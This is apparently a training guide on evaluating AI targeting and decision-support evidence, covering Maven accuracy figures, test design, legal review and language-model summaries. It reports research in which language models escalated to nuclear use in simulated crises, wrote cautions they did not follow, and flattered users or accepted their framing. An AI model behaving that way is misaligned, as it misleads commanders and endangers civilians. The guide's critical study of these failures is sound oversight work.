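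Most real cases lie between these extremes. Two recognition programs from different companies may have learned from the same labelled images, and a camera and a radar may both mistake a good decoy for the real thing. Shared databases make copying harder to spot. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), one defining function of an AI decision-support system is to share a knowledge base so that everyone works from a common understanding. That helps coordination, but an officer who phones another headquarters for a second opinion may hear the same database entry read back.

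Old entries spread in the same way. After an American strike on a school in Iran in February 2026 killed nearly 200 people, reports suggested that the intelligence databases on Iran may have been out of date, according to Inside Story. If so, feeds that drew on those databases could have agreed with each other and all been wrong about the building. A trainer could put an old entry in the truck's file, so that commanders have to check the date of each observation as well as its source.

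### What the public figures for Maven show

Maven has been in use since 2017, and a trainer can use its published figures to show that a percentage means little without a definition. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that within a week of its first combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. These were different deployments, but both figures could be true of a single system, just as the launcher software is 98.9% accurate even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

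*Point, click, destroy* mentions strange errors from those years, in which the algorithms labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, according to figures that became public in 2024. Those figures describe older models. In one test that the corps's Colonel Joe O'Callaghan described to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software alone scored 44% and people alone about 85%, but people using the software's suggestions of where to look exceeded 95%. If that result holds up, software that performs much worse than an analyst can still improve the analyst's performance. But the three scores may not measure the same thing. The magazine calls the two lower figures "precision", while O'Callaghan described the highest as a capability "to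 identify what to look for", which sounds closer to recall. A test could show a large gain in recall without measuring how many false leads the analysts followed.

Accuracy drops sharply in poor or unfamiliar conditions. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people moved against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn of the same failure when a model trained in forests has to identify vehicles in a desert. Manson told Bateman that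 Maven's developers responded in Ukraine by gathering new satellite images and retraining overnight. That may well have improved the software, but it also means that an accuracy figure can be out of date within a day.

The most informative recent error figure also comes from Ukraine. Long after its deployment there, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 200 square kilometres would produce 2,000 false detections for analysts to reject. The figure gives a good idea of their workload, but calculating precision would also require the number of correct detections.

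Official statements are more favourable and harder to check. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models have improved to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That could be true for clear images of common vehicles but false for images taken in snow. Other official numbers measure the volume of work, not how often the software was right. The agency's director said computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. When reporters asked about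 Maven's performance in that war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Critics' evidence has a similar gap. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm from American operations in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This finding counts against the claim that better recognition automatically protects civilians, but it does not show that recognition errors caused the rise. The United States keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, and more frequent attacks can harm more people even if the software stays the same.

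### Questions to ask about any stated accuracy

An examiner can hand the learner a one-line claim, such as "98.9% accurate at detecting missile launchers", and ask what else they need to know before relying on it. A learner who has followed the launcher example should be able to ask most of these questions, and explain how the answers would affect the decision:

- Is the figure accuracy, precision or recall? If the supplier isn't sure, can it provide the four counts of correct flags, false flags, misses and correct non-flags?
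- How common were real targets in the test, and how common will they be where we use the software?
- What was the threshold, who chose it, and what do the figures look like at a stricter and a looser setting?
- What exactly did the labels record, who made them, and how often did the labellers disagree?
- Where and in what weather did the test take place, and has anyone changed the software since?
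- If the claim compares the software with people, did they have the same images and enough time, and did the testers count false flags as well as misses?
- Which objects does the software most often mistake for a target, and are there many of them in the area?
- What other evidence would we have for a particular target, and does any of it come from an observation that this software did not produce?

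## Teaching how to read test evidence

A supplier that claims its software finds 90% of missile launchers will usually offer a test report. The report describes what one version of the software did on particular occasions, but the approver has to decide, for example, whether the software will work next winter, on another front, with a tired analyst at the screen. Learners therefore need practice in judging how far a test result applies to the planned use.

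### Testing the model, the whole system and the unit in the field

The cheapest tests use stored data. Testers run the model, meaning the trained recognition program by itself, on images the developers kept out of its training, and compare its labels with the ones people gave. The precision and recall in the launcher example could come from a test like this. Testers can get through thousands of images in an afternoon and repeat the test exactly. But every stored image came from a working camera and nobody had to act on the results, so the test doesn't show what happens when a camera fails or how operators use the labels.

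A test of the whole system also covers the display, the data link and the people who use them. Suppose the model flags 90 of 100 launchers and 99 other vehicles, as before, and analysts have 20 seconds to review each flag. They wrongly dismiss 18 of the launchers and correctly reject 80 of the other vehicles. The commander then receives 72 launchers and 19 mistakes, so recall falls from 90% to 72% while precision rises from 48% to 79%. A test of the model alone could not have predicted the new recall or precision.

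In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in the field, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. This exposes problems that no one thought to include in a dataset. For example, a lens may ice over, or air defences may force crews to fly higher than the engineers expected, so that each truck covers fewer pixels. Field tests are expensive, so few are run, and even a good one differs from war. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, and add that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield either.

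A trainer can write faults on cards and ask trainees at which level of testing each one would first have been noticed. Tests on stored data should show that a system confuses cranes with launchers, if the data include cranes. Discovering that analysts overlook the warning that an image is three days old requires tests with real users, and discovering that the battery dies after an hour at minus 15 requires a field test in the cold.

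### Results from the wrong conditions

A good average can hide the effect of distribution shift. Suppose the 90% recall comes from a test on 1,000 images of launchers, 900 of them filmed on open farmland in summer and 100 in snow. The software found 855 of the summer launchers (95%) and 45 of those in snow (45%), for a total of 900 out of 1,000. An army that uses this software only in winter should expect it to miss more than half of the launchers, even though the supplier's 90% was correct and the software is unchanged.

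Approvers should therefore ask for results broken down by terrain, season and weather, with the number of trials in each group. A breakdown gives no information about conditions the testers left out. If the enemy starts mounting launchers on a new type of lorry, for example, the test contains no images of it, and recall for that lorry could be anything from zero to 100%.

Repeated testing in one place can also make a system worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the engineers correct a fault and test again, they fit the weapon more closely to European conditions. It may then do badly in tropical settings, even though its training data included them. The scenario is hypothetical, but engineers know the same problem from civilian machine learning. An approver can ask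 whether the final test used places and images that the engineers had never used for tuning.

Enemies can also look for a system's weak points. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that they can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes. A failure rate measured on ordinary vehicles does not apply to disguised ones. Approvers don't need to know the methods of deception, but they do need to know whether people independent of the developers tried to fool the system, how much time they had, and whether its users noticed when it was fooled.

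### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the supplier now reports that the system completed 300 full runs, from the drone's take-off to the target nomination, without nominating a wrong vehicle. Many people would conclude that the system almost never fails.

A system that fails fairly often can still pass 300 trials in a row by luck. If its true failure rate were 1%, each trial would have a 99% chance of success, and the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, so a clean record would not be surprising. At 2%, it would be only 0.2%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cut-off, so they say that 300 trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%.

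For any number of clean trials *n*, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would bring in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 |
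| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 |

The real rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot distinguish a perfect system from one that would nominate ten wrong vehicles in 1,000 uses. If a missile is so expensive that testers can fire only 30, a failure rate of about 10% remains possible even if none of them fail. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

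Learners can see this with a spreadsheet that simulates a system with a 1% failure rate. Each learner runs 300 trials. In a class of 20, on average one person will see no failures, and the trainer can ask that person whether they would have approved the system.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 runs used ten trucks, 30 times each, and the software always treats a given truck the same way, the supplier has only ten independent trials. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26% (the 3 ÷ *n* shortcut slightly overstates the limit for so few trials). The planned use must also resemble the trials. After 300 clean runs in summer, the 1% limit applies only to summer conditions, and no formula can extend it to snow.

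### Updates, and systems that keep learning

If the engineers retrain the software on new images of snow, the training can change any of the model's numbers, including those that helped it recognise launchers on dry farmland. The new version may be better in winter and worse in summer, and the 300 clean runs were done with the old version. Changes outside the model, such as a new camera or a different threshold, can have a similar effect.

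Repeating every field test after every update would take so long that soldiers might be left using software known to be faulty. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance which changes require which tests. The engineers could rerun the stored-data tests after every change, to check that nothing has become worse, and repeat trials with users whenever the display or the threshold changes. They could run new field trials after any retraining for a new region or type of target. An approver should at least compare the version number in the test report with the one on the machine.

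Some systems also change without anyone issuing an update. Areej distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data, from continual-learning systems, which keep adjusting to new data after deployment. She notes that most AI systems are static, and a static model stays the same until someone replaces it, so Assaad and Dorsey's description of machine-learning models as "inherently dynamic" is too broad. Areej also acknowledges that the recent drone attacks in Ukraine she describes did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data.

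If a weapon kept learning after its test, it would soon differ from the version that passed. Two weapons from the same batch could behave differently after a month on different fronts, and an enemy could try to influence what they learned. Areej argues for continuous monitoring, limits on where and when adaptive systems may operate, and a reliable way to intervene, switch them off or reassess them. An approver could also require the weapon to collect data in the field but learn from it only at a base, where engineers test the result before anyone uses it. The weapon would adapt more slowly, but each version in use would have a test record.

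### What the weapons review asks, and what lawyers need from engineers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The answer can therefore be conditional. A lawyer might find a weapon lawful at sea but not in a town, or lawful only against radars. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. These reviews are separate from the senior approval it requires for some autonomous weapons.

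Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems need such a review, since they recommend targets but do not attack them. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, find no global consensus. They set out four criteria that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposed for deciding which systems to review:

- Could the system make it harder for the state to comply with humanitarian law?
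- Is it integral to military decisions?
- Does it provide intelligence that a commander can act on, rather than just present information?
- Is it intended to have direct or indirect effects on the battlefield, and capable of having them?

The launcher software would probably meet all four because it nominates vehicles for attack, while a program that predicts engine failures probably would not. A translation program is harder to classify, because it wasn't designed to find targets but a mistranslated word can lead to a strike.

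Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks procurement. Armies already test new systems extensively before buying them, and they could add a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. They concede that without a formal weapons review, a system may receive less scrutiny under humanitarian law.

Their reply depends on thorough testing. Assaad and Dorsey report that developers and militaries have often sidelined testing to field systems quickly, and Trabucco and Larsen themselves note that some states have changed their procurement to keep up with AI. A procurement test also checks whether a product meets its specification, which may not mention ambulances. Klonowska's argument is therefore stronger for software that nominates targets. But a review before deployment is not enough. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one, because the main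 problems come from how people use them.

Legislators can also avoid the dispute by basing the duty to test on what a system does. A subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The updated policies would have to cover testing, auditability and "rapid revalidation", which presumably means quick retesting after changes. Congress is still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

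The lawyer cannot review the launcher software using a single accuracy figure. To judge whether soldiers can use it and still distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, the lawyer needs error rates for each kind of place where the army plans to use it, and a list of what it mistakes for launchers. A 1% error rate raises different legal problems if the software mistakes empty sheds for launchers than if it mistakes school buses for them. To advise on precautions, the lawyer has to know what the user sees, how long the user has to decide, and whether the system warns the user about unfamiliar objects.

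Engineers should also state what they did not test. Assaad and Dorsey note that developers rarely build in safeguards for judging proportionality, and doubt that such safeguards are technically possible. If they are right, the lawyer must find out who will weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and whether that person will have the necessary information. The written review should state the system's version, its permitted uses and the changes that would require a new review. Commanders in the field also need some of this information. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard of a responsible commander.

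### Who checks the tests in the United States

The people who manage a weapons programme usually want it to succeed, so whoever approves it benefits from a second opinion. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) provides one. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures such as the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. DOT&E assesses whether operational and live-fire tests were adequate. Live-fire tests examine how well weapons destroy targets and how well equipment survives being hit.

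In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 posts by January 2026. The land warfare section had 19 posts before the order, four after it and five in January.

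The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had merged or ended. But staff told GAO that each of them now covered more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO.

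GAO's warning about faults relies largely on interviews with staff who had just lost most of their colleagues, and GAO does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a hidden defect because of the cuts. The figures also do not separate AI from other programmes. Still, the loss of posts and expertise is well documented, and a defect that nobody looked for would be hard to find afterwards. Hegseth may also be right that the cuts would speed up delivery. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said that weapons could arrive sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

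Congress has pushed back through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Warren's office argues in its letter that the Pentagon is not complying. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workload and staffing.

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is plausible for future reports, but it is a weaker reason to hide old ones that anyone could have downloaded for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)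 adds that the office is legally required to publish the reports online. Trainers can still use the reports, which make good class material, because the watchdog group POGO has archived them.

### A test summary to mark

Before learners try a real report, they can practise on a short invented one:

> *Vehicle recognition system, version 3.2. Our test team conducted 300 trials at two desert ranges between May and August. The system identified the missile launcher in every trial. Ten analysts tried the display and rated it easy to use. After the trials we improved the system's performance in low light. It is ready for operational use in all regions.*

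The trainer asks learners to underline each claim and write down what is missing. A full set of answers might look like this:

| Claim in the summary | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Our test team" | Any check by people who do not work for the supplier |
| "300 trials" | How many different launchers, days and crews took part, and so how many trials were independent |
| "two desert ranges between May and August" | Results from forests, towns, snow and civilian traffic, and from any attempt to deceive the system |
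| "identified the missile launcher in every trial" | The number of false flags; a program that flagged every vehicle would get the same result |
| "rated it easy to use" | Whether the analysts made correct decisions, and how quickly |
| "After the trials we improved" | Any results for the version on sale |
| "ready for operational use in all regions" | A field test with an ordinary unit, a list of uses to avoid, and the legal review |

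Learners should also say what the summary does support. If the trials were independent, then at 95% confidence they rule out a miss rate above about 1% for the earlier version at similar desert ranges in summer. An official could reasonably use that result to justify paying for a winter trial of the current version, with ordinary traffic on the roads.

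## Teaching what language models add to military decision support

The file on the truck contained a detection score and a machine-written summary of radio traffic. Testers can count a detector's errors because its labels come from a fixed list. Errors in a summary are harder to count because a language model can write almost any sentence. One paragraph may contain five true statements and a false one, and leave out the most important report. Someone who has learned to question a detection score therefore needs a separate lesson on questioning written summaries.

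### From the next word to the agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it much as they train recognition software, but to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions.

When a user types something, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose an officer asks the model to identify a truck, and after the words "The vehicle is probably a" the model gives "launcher" 50%, "lorry" 30% and everything else 20%. Many chat tools choose at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the officer may get "launcher" the first time and "lorry" the second. The 50% is an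 estimate of how likely "launcher" is to come next in the text, and nobody has checked it against the vehicles in the district.

On its own, a language model can use only what it retained from training and what is in the current conversation, so it lacks this morning's reports. Developers can supply them by connecting the model to a database. Search software finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to it, and the model writes an answer from the combined text. If the search misses a report because someone spelled the village's name differently, the answer will omit that report but read just as smoothly.

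A model can also use other programs by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a database query. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. An agent repeats this cycle. Given the goal "prepare a file on this truck", the model writes a first step, software carries it out, the model writes another step based on the result, and so on until the model writes that the file is complete.

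Mistakes carry forward from step to step. If two villages share a name and the agent looks up the wrong one, it may do every later step correctly but for the wrong place. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and nothing catches its mistakes, it will get all ten steps of a ten-step task right only about 60% of the time. Agents that recheck their work can do better, but a person who sees only the finished file can't tell whether the agent caught its mistakes.

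Agents can also act, so one with permission to edit a shared target list may spread a mistake before anyone has read it, whereas a chat tool's mistake has no effect until somebody uses it. An approver should ask for a list of everything the agent may do without a person's consent, and for a log of its steps.

### What militaries use, and what people only report

Much of the public information about language models in Maven Smart System comes from unnamed sources. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, the Pentagon began adding Anthropic's model Claude to Maven in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of a BBC investigation, adds that the models helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

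Public accounts conflict on when Claude left Maven. The Pentagon decided to replace it after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October an official said the department had stopped using it. An investigator would need Maven's own records to find out which model wrote a particular summary in September.

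Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Neither remark is about accuracy. When the model behind a familiar interface changes, users' experience with the old model is a poor guide to how much they should trust the new one.

Staff also have general-purpose chat tools. The Pentagon's portal for these, GenAI.mil, recently added OpenAI and xAI models to Google's Gemini, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. One official told Vincent they turned away any staff product that had not been through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. That rule encourages use, but it would be better if it also required authors to say which passages a person had checked. Another official complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil. In July, the Pentagon team behind the portal was teaching sailors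 in Hawaii to build agents, so what staff can do may depend on where they work.

COA-GPT, a planning tool from the US Army Research Laboratory, is better documented. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) published the instructions they gave its model, then GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions contain short extracts from military doctrine and a list of permitted orders. Planners add the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action, each with an order for every friendly unit. Planners can then ask for changes in plain English.

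The researchers tested the tool in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which an American task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4% below that of a human expert. This is less impressive than it sounds:

- The 50 battles came from only five plans, so they are not 50 independent trials.
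- The "human feedback" that improved the plans consisted of two fixed tactical instructions, so the score partly reflects the tactics of whoever wrote them.
- COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Its units kept their first orders throughout the battle, while the expert could change orders at any time.
- The enemy defended fixed positions, and the scoring rewarded advances and enemy losses without any penalty for civilian harm.

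In July 2026, COA-GPT was still an experimental platform. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that soldiers tried it in a large exercise in California, where leaders could direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory says COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no figures on the plans' quality. If a plan takes seconds to write and an hour to check, a commander in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the check.

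### Errors in fluent text

Training favours plausible text, which may be false. If the source reports don't give the number of an enemy unit, a model may invent one in the right format. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that there are generally no tools yet that detect such failures automatically or alert operators when an output is more likely to be wrong. A model's false sentences are as well written as its true ones, so officers can't judge reliability by the quality of the writing. Those who have learned to distrust a badly written report from a junior analyst have to unlearn that habit when they read a model's output.

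The best recent measurements show how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each model every question five times with the options in a new random order each time. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one.

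Those figures could come from models that strongly favoured one answer rather than choosing at random. A model that picked its favourite answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. But an officer who asks once cannot know whether the answer is the usual one. Asking five times takes little effort, and if the answers disagree, the officer has good reason to go back to the evidence. Agreement is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake five times.

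Models also tend to accept the user's assumptions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An officer who asks "Why is this truck a launcher?" has supplied the conclusion and will probably get a list of reasons. Jensen and colleagues tested a related kind of pressure by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options significantly more often, and DeepSeek showed the largest rise, at 8.3 percentage points. In class, learners can give a model the same file, with half asking for evidence that the truck is a launcher and half asking for evidence that it is a farm vehicle, and then compare the answers.

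A summary has to omit some information, and that information may change the decision. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises and wrote an assessment and a forecast before each move. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only another threat. A superior who received a one-line report of the forecast would not have seen the warning.

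The reasons a model gives are also generated text, and may not be what produced the answer. In another of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. The written caution had no visible effect on the choice, though Payne treats such passages as the models' actual reasoning. COA-GPT's instructions require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, so it would probably produce such an explanation even for an impossible plan.

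A trainer can demonstrate this by giving a model the truck's file twice, the second time with the added line "The colonel is sure it is a launcher." If the answer changes and the explanation never mentions the colonel, the learners have seen that an explanation can leave out a cause. The explanation can still be useful, because an analyst can check whether the stated reasons are true and whether together they justify the conclusion. An investigator should not treat it as a record of why the system gave its answer.

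### What simulated crises show

Researchers have studied whether a model's advice would push leaders towards war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now outdated, but later studies have followed the same approach.

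Payne's study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. When the models held back, they only reduced the level of violence.

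GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, a rule that simulated accidents turned GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into all-out war, so quoting "three nuclear wars" without mentioning the rule exaggerates the finding.

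Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on single decisions instead of running a contest, and the results were less dramatic. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected 380,560 responses. On escalation, the share recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. The average share was 31% when the models advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in national doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

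These results may depend on the prompts and scenarios. Payne's models played rival leaders in a game with winners and losers, a very different task from summarising reports for a headquarters. Jensen and colleagues gave models fixed options, and when they added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Better instructions may also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two simple interventions that need little expertise, though only with one smaller model that had no safety training.

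Dependence on prompts is a problem, however, because hurried staff write the prompts in a real headquarters. Prompt wording also doesn't fully explain how the models behave. In the 2024 experiments, none of several changes to the instructions made a statistically significant difference to how often GPT-4 took violent or nuclear actions, although some did for GPT-3.5. Wording also cannot explain why Jensen and colleagues got different answers to the same question.

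The objection is right that these studies do not predict what Maven would recommend, since none of them tested it. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether officers would have been more restrained or more consistent. An approver can reasonably use the studies to demand repeated tests of Maven itself, with its own instructions and data, on the kinds of questions its users will ask. Consistency in those tests would not be enough, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

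### The case for staff work outside targeting

If language models are unreliable advisers in a crisis, their best military uses may be more routine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI decision support could improve other staff work as much as it improved targeting, and they examine two cases in detail.

The first is artillery ammunition. Maven lets units fire faster, so they run out sooner. Planners currently collect stock reports, which are often incomplete, and coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven track stocks, trucks and routes and keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve.

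The second is the 72-hour cycle in which American headquarters match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. Staff do much of this with spreadsheets and slides, and different copies end up with different information. If someone moves a building to the no-strike list and a colleague works from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb it. A shared system could prevent that mistake, and scheduling software like the kind parcel companies use could produce the aircraft assignment plan in minutes, leaving a few hours for people to review it.

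Conventional scheduling software would do most of the work, and the language model would handle only narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to share with allies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reject the idea of a single agent that does everything, and they think the main obstacle is data. Software cannot assign a pilot to a missile mission if the record of who is qualified to fire that missile exists only in the squadron's files.

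The brief makes a good case for where to try these tools, but it does not measure any gains, because the systems it proposes do not exist yet. Its benchmark is that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but much besides Maven changed in those 19 years. Staff work is also not always low-risk. An error in the ammunition plan may leave a unit unable to defend itself, and the air tasking cycle determines which buildings aircraft attack. Maven is nevertheless expanding toward such work. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

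### Tracing a summary to its sources

For an exercise, the trainer hands out three invented source reports:

- **Drone log.** 06:10: long covered truck under trees north of the village. 11:30: same truck, same place.
- **Radio intercept, machine translation.** 07:40: a man says "the long one will be ready by evening". Speaker and location unknown.
- **Liaison officer's note.** 09:00: a farm cooperative is moving irrigation pipes this week on long covered trucks, which it parks north of the village.

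The learners also get a summary of these reports, supposedly by a language model:

> *At 06:10 a drone filmed a long covered truck under trees north of the village (drone log). The truck was in the same place at 11:30 (drone log). At 07:40 a man said by radio that "the long one" would be ready by evening (radio intercept). He was speaking from the truck (radio intercept).*

Learners have ten minutes to find each statement in the source it cites and mark whether the source supports it.

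| Statement | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|
| A drone filmed the truck at 06:10 | Yes |
| The truck was in the same place at 11:30 | Yes |
| A man said "the long one" would be ready by evening | Yes, if the translation is right |
| He was speaking from the truck | No; the intercept gives no location |

The last statement is dangerous because it turns two separate observations into one story about a launcher preparing to fire. It also cites a real report, so a learner who checks only that each citation exists will accept it. A learner who marks it as false is also mistaken, because the man may have been in the truck, although nothing in the reports shows that he was.

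To find the omission, learners have to take each source in turn and ask whether the summary includes what a commander would need from it, because checking the summary line by line will not reveal what is missing. The summary leaves out the liaison officer's note, which offers an innocent explanation for both the truck and "the long one". The two checks correspond to precision and recall, which the learners already know. The share of the summary's statements that the sources support, here three out of four, is like precision, and the share of important facts that the summary includes is like recall.

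Finally, the trainer asks what the learners would do next. Good answers include having a linguist listen to the recording and asking the cooperative where its trucks are. As with the test reports, some learners should get an accurate summary instead. In a harder version, the trainer moves the liaison officer's note from the handout to a searchable database, where the village's name is spelled differently. Learners who check the summary only against the reports in front of them will miss the note, and the model's search might have missed it too.

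## Teaching where the human decision lies in an autonomous weapon

A commander who doubts the file on the truck can send for a linguist before approving an attack, but an autonomous weapon may act on the final label before anyone sees it. People make most of the decision earlier, when they limit what the weapon can attack, where, and for how long. Trainers should teach those limits in at least as much detail as the moment of firing.

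### The limits a commander sets before launch

Suppose the army wants to search a valley for missile launchers with a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The commander has five limits to set, or to accept from whoever designed the weapon:

- Target type: "a radar that is transmitting" is a narrow description, because few civilian objects give off such signals. "A military vehicle" brings back all the labelling problems of recognition software.
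- Area: the weapon may search the valley but not the village at its southern end.
- Duration: the weapon stops searching after a set time, whether or not it has found anything.
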